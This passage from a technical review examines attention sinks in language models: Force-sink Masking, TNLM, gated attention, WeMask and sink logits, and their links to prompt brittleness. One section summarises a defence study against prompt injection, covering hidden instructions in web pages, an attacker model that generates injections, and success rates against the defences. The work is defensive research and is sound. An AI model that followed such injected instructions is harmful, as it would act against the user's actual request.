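Unlike those who want to remove the sink, Peng and colleagues argue that models benefit from a stable one and that standard training builds it too slowly. They propose two ways to build it faster, neither of which adds parameters.

The first method, Transformer-Native LM Loss (TNLM), leaves the prediction of the first token after BOS out of the training loss. In a text that begins "The capital of France", the model normally has to predict "The" from the BOS token alone. This task teaches the model little about language and competes with the BOS token's role as a sink.

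The second method, Force-sink Masking, reserves 16 of the 2,048 entries in each token's vector in the paper's models for the first token. Before every layer, it sets all the other entries to zero for the first token and sets the reserved 16 to zero for every other token. Each layer can therefore easily recognize the first token, and the model no longer needs massive activations to outweigh that token's content.

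Peng and colleagues compared both methods with gated attention in models of about 1.4 billion parameters. They enlarged the feed-forward networks of the ungated models to make up for the gate's extra parameters. The ranges in the table cover three learning rates, and the scores are averages over five commonsense and science tests.

| Method | Sink rate, 20 billion tokens | Score, 20 billion tokens | Sink rate, 100 billion tokens | Score, 100 billion tokens |
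|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard training** | 33–68% | 52.3–54.0 | 86% | 61.6 |
| **Gated attention** | 0.5–1% | 54.6–56.0 | 2% | 61.6 |
| **Force-sink Masking** | 71–76% | 54.6–55.9 | 93% | 61.1 |
| **TNLM** | 51–57% | 53.9–55.4 | 72% | 61.2 |
| **Force-sink Masking and TNLM** | 72–77% | 54.2–56.0 | 93% | 61.2 |

After 20 billion tokens, gated attention and Force-sink Masking had both raised the average score by about two points at every learning rate. Gated attention had almost eliminated the sink while Force-sink Masking had strengthened it, so it is hard to argue that the sink itself is a defect. A more plausible explanation is that a head needs a reliable way to add nothing, and either a gate or a ready-made sink provides one early in training.

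Peng and colleagues go further and conclude that a higher sink rate consistently goes with better performance, but their results do not support this. Gated attention had almost no sink but did as well as Force-sink Masking. TNLM improved the scores at all three learning rates but lowered the sink rate at two of them. Among the standard models, the one with the weakest sink had the highest score.

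The advantage also disappeared with more training. After 100 billion tokens, the standard model had a sink in 86% of its heads, and every method's average was within half a point of the standard model's. Peng and colleagues write that their methods still consistently outperform the standard model, but most of these averages are slightly lower. A version of Force-sink Masking that reserves 32 entries instead of 16 did a little better, at 61.9. All the modified models also beat the standard model by 0.4 to 2.3 points on Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage and is not part of the average.

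This pattern suggests that the methods mainly save training time. If so, they would do little for a model trained on trillions of tokens. The evidence is mixed for gated attention, since Qiu and colleagues still found better scores with it after 400 billion tokens, in larger mixture-of-experts models.

### Changing a model after training

Most of these methods require training a new model, which is expensive. Shi and colleagues tested two ways to weaken the sink in an existing model. The first adds gates and fine-tunes the model with them. The second, their own method WeMask, sets some entries of the first token's vector to zero before each attention step, starting where massive activations arise. These are the entries with the largest learned normalization scales. Developers can apply WeMask during fine-tuning or add it afterwards without further training.

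They compared the methods on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with five sets of questions about general knowledge, science and everyday reasoning. WeMask removed 10% of the entries. These are the average scores:

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **No fine-tuning** | 34.4 | 40.3 |
| **Ordinary fine-tuning** | 73.2 | 77.8 |
| **Fine-tuning with added gates** | 69.8 | 71.4 |
| **Ordinary fine-tuning, then WeMask** | 73.8 | 78.0 |
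| **Fine-tuning with WeMask** | 73.7 | 78.5 |

The right baseline for the added gates is ordinary fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 18% on a set of science questions, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among the usual four options, so it was probably not answering in the form the test expected. Any fine-tuning would correct much of that. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the added gates lowered the average score by about 3 points in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one.

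Shi and colleagues suggest that gates added this late disrupt what the model has already learned. The gates' initial values could cause this disruption. If the gate weights start at zero, every gate starts at $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, which halves the output of every head in every layer. This makes little difference when the head in the worked example is inactive, since its output is already close to zero. But when the head finds a relevant token, it passes on only half of the output that later layers were trained to use.

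Starting the gates close to 1 would avoid this damage, but the model would then gain little from using them, because its sink already lets heads do nothing. A model trained with gates from the beginning never relies on a sink. Adding a sink logit late would probably have the same problem. A very low starting value would do no harm, but the first token would already be absorbing the spare attention.

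The comparison is therefore evidence against only one way of adding gates. Shi and colleagues don't state the gates' starting values. They also report only benchmark scores for the gated models, so it is unclear whether the gates weakened the sink. Much longer training with gates that start open might give a better result.

WeMask improves on ordinary fine-tuning by 0.6 points or less. On a slightly different set of tests, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B averaged 64.4 without WeMask and 64.7 with half of the entries masked, but only 37.9 with all of them masked.

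The softmax formula can explain this collapse. If the first token's vector is all zeros when it enters an attention layer without bias terms, its key and value are also zero. Its score is then 0 for every query, so it adds exactly 1 to the denominator and nothing to the output. This has the same effect as Miller's added 1, but the model's heads haven't been trained with it and so haven't learned to lower their other scores. In the worked head, each ordinary token's weight would jump from 0.66% to 25%. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the model with all the entries masked, its average recovered to 62.2, so most of the damage came from the sudden change.

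The effect also depended on which entries they masked. Masking those with the largest values, which make up the massive activations, reduced Qwen3-4B's score on one commonsense test from 80% to 49%, about chance. Those entries largely determine the first token's key, so the sink depends on them. WeMask weakens the sink without destroying it because it leaves enough of them in place.

### What each method predicts for a missing BOS token

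The studies did not test these models with and without a BOS token, but their designs lead to different predictions.

With a sink logit, a 1 added to the softmax denominator, or sigmoid attention, a head can stay inactive without using a token as a sink, so removing the BOS token should not activate it. This holds only for heads that use the alternative. In MiniMax's test model, several heads still used the first token as their sink, so they would need another token to replace it if it were removed. A model with a sink logit could also still depend on the BOS token if every training text began with it.

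A model with a dedicated sink token depends on software to add it. Leaving the token out would cause the same kind of failure as leaving out Gemma's BOS token, and adding it twice could make the sink too strong.

Force-sink Masking should preserve the sink whatever token comes first, because it acts on the position. But the content of the first word could be lost. If the BOS token were missing from the instruction "Never mention prices", the word "Never" would keep only 16 of the 2,048 entries in its vector, and later tokens might get very little information from it. TNLM changes only the training loss, so a model trained with it should depend on the BOS token about as much as a standard model trained on the same texts.

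Adding gates or masks by fine-tuning would leave most of the original model's behavior in place. Qwen models have no BOS token, so they have no dependence on one to remove, but the change might affect how they respond to the turn marker that their chat template puts first.

None of these methods changes what a chat model has learned about the other tokens in its template. A sink logit or a gate would give attention heads another way to contribute nothing, but a prompt with the wrong role markers would still lack the tokens the model associates with its role as an assistant.

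## Whether models with weaker sinks are less brittle

No published study appears to test directly whether models with weaker sinks are less brittle. A direct test would make the same prompt edits for models that differ only in whether they have a gate or a learned sink logit, and compare how much their answers change. Studies of these designs mostly report perplexity and benchmark scores, neither of which measures robustness.

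Models can have nearly the same loss on normal text but differ greatly in robustness. In Wang's experiment with corrupted value vectors, sink logits prevented about four fifths of the damage from the corruption in models with 124 million parameters, but lowered the loss on normal text by only 0.005. The evidence on edited prompts is much weaker.

### Prompt changes in released models

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on a model of that name, compares its sensitivity with that of GPT-OSS-20B, which has sink logits, and a Qwen3 model with ordinary softmax attention. The researchers varied the wording of the instructions, their level of detail, the required form of the answer and the place of the problem in the prompt. They averaged the accuracy for each prompt over eight runs and took the standard deviation across prompts, in percentage points:

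| Test | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA** (science) | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1.91 |
| **MMLU-Pro** (exam questions) | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.46 |
| **Competition mathematics** | 0.77 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| **LiveCodeBench** (programming) | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

GPT-OSS was the most sensitive model on three of the four tests, so a sink logit does not guarantee stable answers. The comparison cannot show whether the sink logit raised or lowered GPT-OSS's sensitivity, because the three models also differ in size, training data and post-training.

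The smallest values could be mostly chance. If the test used the common 198-question version of GPQA, a model with a 50% chance of being right on each of a tenth of the questions would have a standard deviation of 0.4 points even if the prompts made no difference. Chance alone can't easily explain the 1.91 for GPT-OSS, since the standard deviation would reach only about 1.3 even if the model had a 50% chance of being right on every question.

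These values are all small compared with the swings of tens of points found in studies of older models, but the edits did not change the BOS token or role markers.

### A changed position encoding

The best evidence from a matched pair of larger models concerns a change to the model rather than the prompt. Qiu and colleagues trained a gated and an ungated model, each on 3.5 trillion tokens in texts of up to 4,096 tokens, and then on another 80 billion tokens in texts of 32,000 tokens. Without further training, they extended the limit to 128,000 tokens using YaRN, which changes how RoPE rotates queries and keys. The table gives the models' scores on RULER, which tests how well a model finds and combines information in long texts.

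| Text length | Ungated, before YaRN | Gated, before YaRN | Ungated, after YaRN | Gated, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4,000** | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| **8,000** | 85.9 | 87.1 | 71.5 | 80.0 |
| **16,000** | 83.2 | 84.6 | 61.2 | 76.7 |
| **32,000** | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| **64,000** | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| **128,000** | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before the change, the two models had almost equal scores at 32,000 tokens. After it, the ungated model's score at that length fell by 42 points and the gated model's fell by 7.

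Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ungated model relies on the sink to control its attention scores, and that the sink adapts badly when the rotation changes. This could happen in the worked head from the earlier sections if the new rotation lowered the first token's score from 5 to 3. The share of attention on the three irrelevant tokens would rise from 2% to 13%, so the head would add more than six times as much to the residual stream. A gate uses the current token's vector before any rotation, so changing the rotation does not affect it directly.

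This large difference fits the idea that an explicit gate turns a head off more robustly than a sink does. But the gate also changes what a head can compute, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the weaker sink. Extending a model with a gate on its values would help separate the two, because that gate improves predictions but leaves a sizeable sink.

The result may also be weak evidence about prompt sensitivity, because YaRN alters the rotation in every layer for every input, while replacing a colon with an arrow in a prompt leaves the rotation as it was in training.

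### Moving a fact in very small models

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, tested the effect of moving information to a different place in the input, an edit that does occur in prompts. They trained four models of about a million parameters with different attention designs. In their test, SinkProbe, a model reads a sequence of filler symbols containing four key-value pairs. The sequence ends with one of the keys, and the model must give the matching value. Moving the matching pair doesn't change the task, so a change in accuracy counts as brittleness.

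Two of the models used softmax attention throughout, one with a gate and one without. The gate made little difference to the sink. The first token received 32% of attention without the gate and 26% with it, a small difference compared with the variation between three training runs of the ungated model, which gave 46%, 9% and 41%. The average gate factor was 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the larger model of Qiu and colleagues, so the gates had stayed mostly open after only 1,500 training steps.

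Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the strength of the sink and the effect of position are separate problems. They write that the gated model had the weaker sink but depended more on position in sequences of 768 symbols. Their own table points the other way:

| Model | Accuracy, pair in first quarter | Accuracy, pair in last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| **Ungated** | 21% | 36% |
| **Gated** | 36% | 36% |

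These results don't reliably support either reading. If each quarter contains about 96 of the 384 test sequences, the 15-point difference between the models has a standard error of about 9 points. Both models had also barely learned the task. They scored 26% and 32% at this length, compared with 25% for picking one of the four values at random. The other two models, which used linear attention in most layers, scored below the 8% expected from guessing among all possible values.

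The gate roughly halved the largest of the massive activations, from 75 to 36, but the change in the sink was well within the variation between training runs.

Changing the training objective gave a more useful result. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the ungated design to predict only the final answer, rather than every symbol along the way, the first token's share of attention fell from 32% to 5%, while accuracy barely changed, from 32% to 33%. The two models have the same architecture and similar ability but very different sinks, so they are suited to a test of brittleness. However, a larger model trained only on final answers would not be a language model.

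### Strong sinks and strict output rules

One set of results seems to favour strong sinks. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, studied language models fine-tuned to handle images as well as text. They measured how much performance fell on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose output rules a program can check, such as a minimum length or an exact phrase.

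To measure the sink in the original language model, they find the token that each head attends to most and take its attention weight $a$. Their measure is the median of

$$\log \frac{a}{1-a}$$

over heads and positions in roughly the last ten layers. The table converts it back to a percentage of attention.

| Original model | Attention to the sink | Image model | Change on IFEval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
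| **Qwen3-8B** | 91% | InternVL3.5 | −1.8 |
| | | Qwen3-VL | −5.4 |
| **Qwen2-7B** | 81% | LLaVA-OneVision | −7.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 76% | InternVL3 | −8.9 |
| | | Qwen2.5-VL | −9.6 |
| **Olmo-3-7B** | 56% | Molmo2-O | −18.7 |

The rank correlation between sink strength and the change on IFEval is 0.97, and it is still 0.88 in a larger set of 17 pairs. Choi and colleagues propose that a strong sink keeps attention stable at each position, and that a model needs this stability to follow exact rules.

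There are good reasons to doubt that the sink causes the difference. The six pairs share only four original models, which also differ in their training data and in how they normalize queries and keys. Choi and colleagues also tracked a smaller model through image training, and most of its loss on IFEval came before its sink weakened. Its score then partly recovered while the sink kept weakening. Within each image model, the first token received almost the same attention in prompts the model passed as in those it failed. InternVL3 gave the first token about 0.005% of its attention but lost half as much on IFEval as Molmo2-O, which gave the first token 25%.

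Disturbing the sink mechanism in a finished model can be harmful. In Qwen3-VL, Choi and colleagues replaced the largest normalization scales, which help to produce the sink, with the average for their layer. The model's IFEval score fell by 44 points. But Qwen3-VL had learned to rely on its sink, and the intervention gave it no substitute, so the result doesn't show how a model trained with gates would behave.

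IFEval also measures whether a model follows rules about its output. A model could follow them well with one prompt layout and badly with another, and these scores would not show the difference.

### Gates against injected instructions

Gates can make a model more robust when developers train them for that purpose. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses gates to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Following those instructions is a particularly dangerous form of brittleness, because the user's request has not changed.

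The software first labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the template. The user's request is trusted, for example, and the contents of a web page are untrusted. Each head then has a learned factor for each combination of labels. If $c_i$ is the label of token $i$ and $s_{ij}$ is the usual attention score, the new attention weights are

$$\tilde a_{ij} = \frac{\sigma(g_{c_i c_j})\,e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m \sigma(g_{c_i c_m})\,e^{s_{im}}}$$

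Suppose a head gives 20% of its attention to the BOS token, 40% to the user's request and 40% to an injected instruction. If the factor is 0.1 for untrusted tokens and 1 for everything else, the shares become 31%, 63% and 6%.

Unlike the gates of Qiu and colleagues, these gates change the attention weights rather than the head's output, and they depend on where a token came from rather than on the content of its vector. The attention weights still add up to one, so a head with nothing to add still needs a sink. In GPT-OSS, the existing sink logit gets its own trainable gate.

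Shilov and colleagues trained another language model to write injections that would succeed, and tested the best ones against each defence. SecAlign, the competing method, fine-tunes the defended model to ignore injected instructions.

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 99% | 82% | 1% |

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded almost every time against both models, although GPT-OSS has a sink logit and Llama does not. A sink logit alone evidently does not protect a model against such attacks.

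The gates' success probably has little to do with the sink either. In another test on GPT-OSS, Shilov and colleagues replaced the learned gates with one fixed factor for untrusted tokens and left the sink logit and template tokens alone. With a factor of about a quarter, attacks on an AI agent succeeded 11.1% of the time. With a factor of about a tenth, they succeeded 1.5% of the time, but the agent completed fewer of its tasks (51% instead of 61%). With the learned gates, attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time and the agent completed 60% of its tasks. Reducing attention to untrusted text therefore stops many attacks without any special treatment of the sink, and learning a separate factor for each head limits the loss in completed tasks. The sink may still contribute, because it automatically gains some of the attention that untrusted tokens lose.

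The same paper contains a striking example of brittleness that comes from fine-tuning. These are Llama-3.3-70B's scores on MMLU-Pro with and without worked examples in the prompt:

| Version | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| **SecAlign** | 68.6% | 16.1% |
| **Learned gates** | 67.9% | 54.8% |

SecAlign left the model's score intact when the prompt had no examples, but the score fell sharply when it did, because the model often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the model had learned habits specific to the single-turn conversations in its training data. It had the same attention design as the undefended model, so fine-tuning alone can turn a drop of 12 points into one of 53. A fair comparison of attention designs therefore has to hold fine-tuning constant.

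### Why a weaker sink could help

In an ordinary model, heads throughout the network attend to the same token to suppress their output, so a problem with that token affects many heads at once. With gated attention, each head computes its own gating factor at each position, so the heads don't all rely on one token to do this. Removing or replacing the first token should then do less damage, provided that the model doesn't use it for anything else.

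A sink used as an off switch also has to share attention with every other token in the prompt. In the worked example, irrelevant tokens get 2% of the head's attention when there are three of them but 40% when there are 100. Padding a system prompt with irrelevant text could therefore switch on a head that should stay off. An output gate of 0.02 lets through 2% of the head's output regardless of the number of tokens.

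A trained head may compensate by adjusting its scores, but the argument still predicts a difference between two designs that otherwise look similar. Gated attention should make a model less sensitive to padding, while a learned sink logit should not, because it competes with the other tokens just as the first token does.

### Why it might make little difference

Weaker sinks may not make models less brittle, mainly because most of the known brittleness comes from the layout of the prompt and from what chat training has taught them about their role markers, rather than from the sinks.

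A gate can be as sensitive as a sink to an edit that changes the vector controlling the gate. Either a sink or a gate could scale the output of the head in the worked example by $\sigma(-3.9)$, or 0.02. That factor rises to $\sigma(-1.9)$, or 0.13, if an edit lowers the first token's score by 2 in the sink's case, or raises the gate's input by 2 in the gate's case. There is no general reason to expect an edit to change the gate's input less than the attention scores.

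A weaker sink may also remain. Kim and colleagues found one at special tokens in gated models, and Lai and colleagues found one at the first token in some heads with sink logits.

Together, these arguments make it plausible that a gate reduces a model's dependence on its first token, and perhaps its sensitivity to padding. They give much less reason to expect a large improvement in how the model handles role markers, layouts or reworded system prompts.

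### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing test would start with base models that differ only in their attention. The designs would include at least ordinary attention, gated attention, a learned sink logit and Force-sink Masking, which strengthens the sink. Force-sink Masking is important because gated attention might make a model more robust for reasons unrelated to its weak sink. If the model with Force-sink Masking improved just as much, a weak sink could not explain the improvement.

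Each design would need two versions, one trained with a BOS token at the start of every text and one trained on many texts that lack it. The two versions should be about equally capable. When Peng and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, the average score on six tests was 58.1 with a BOS token and 58.2 without.

Because the sink varied so much between training runs in SinkProbe, each version should also be trained at least three times with different random seeds, for a total of at least 24 models. Wang's models with 350 million parameters took 29 to 47 hours each to train, so 24 similar runs would take roughly 700 to 1,100 hours on the same hardware. Models of that size would do little better than guessing on hard exam questions, so the test would have to use easier tasks or larger models. Starting with the gated and ungated models that Qiu and colleagues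 released would take less compute, but one pair cannot show how much the result depends on the training run.

The researchers would then fine-tune all the models for chat on the same conversations, with the same template and settings. They should measure the sink again afterwards, since the work on image models shows that fine-tuning can weaken it. They should report both the first-token attention share and the sink rate because, according to Su and colleagues' survey, the field has no standard way to compare how well different gates weaken the sink.

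The test would combine four changes to the prompt:

- **BOS token:** present or absent.
- **Role markers:** the ones from fine-tuning or unfamiliar ones, with the same first token.
- **Question layout:** five versions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses five that differ only in details such as "Answers" or "ANSWERS", one colon or two, and "A." or "A)".
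- **System prompt:** four wordings of the same instruction. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) describes the assistant as "helpful", "useful", "smart" or "friendly".

Every combination gives 80 prompts for each question. The models should always choose the most probable next token, so that random sampling doesn't change their answers. The scoring should accept correct answers in any form.

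Accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change, because gains and losses can cancel. In Choi and colleagues' results, InternVL3.5 failed 43 prompts that the original language model had passed and passed 33 that the original had failed. Its score fell by only 1.8 points, but the outcome changed on 14% of the prompts. The experiment should therefore report both the spread in accuracy and the share of answers that differ from those to a reference prompt. The second measure also counts changes from one wrong answer to another.

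The numbers in the next table are invented. They show what the result might look like for ordinary and gated models trained with a BOS token at the start of every text and tested on 1,000 questions. The spread is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst versions of the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Changed answers, ordinary | Changed answers, gated | Spread, ordinary | Spread, gated |
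|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BOS token removed** | 18% | 6% | 9 | 2 |
| **Role markers replaced** | 31% | 30% | 16 | 15 |
| **Layout changed** | 14% | 13% | 4 | 4 |
| **System prompt reworded** | 7% | 7% | 1 | 1 |

The important comparison is between the two designs within each row. The share of answers that change when the BOS token is removed is 12 percentage points lower in the gated model, while the other differences are at most 1 point. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points for the BOS difference and 2 points for the others, so only the BOS difference is clearly larger than chance would explain. This result would mean that gated attention makes the model less dependent on its BOS token but has almost no effect on the other kinds of brittleness.

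The difference would also have to hold across training runs. If three pairs of models gave differences of 11, 12 and 13 points, the gate would be a convincing explanation. If they gave 25, 12 and −1, the average would be the same, but the result could easily be due to chance variation in training.

If the gated model instead changed a third fewer answers in every row, it might be more robust, or it might just respond less to its prompt. The researchers could distinguish these by adding instructions that should change the answer, such as a request to choose the least suitable option. If the gated model also followed these less often, its apparent robustness would have come with worse instruction-following. They should also compare the designs on questions that both models answer correctly with the reference prompt, because a more capable model has fewer uncertain answers to change.

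The other designs would help identify the cause. If Force-sink Masking also reduced the changes after BOS removal from 18% to 6%, the benefit would come from having an off switch that works with any first token, rather than from a weak sink. Adding 100 irrelevant tokens to the system prompt would separately test the prediction that gated attention helps with padding and a sink logit does not.

For the models trained on many texts without a BOS token, the architecture might not matter to this part of the problem. If removing the token changed only 3% of these models' answers with either kind of attention, developers could get most of the benefit by varying the start of their training texts, without changing the attention.
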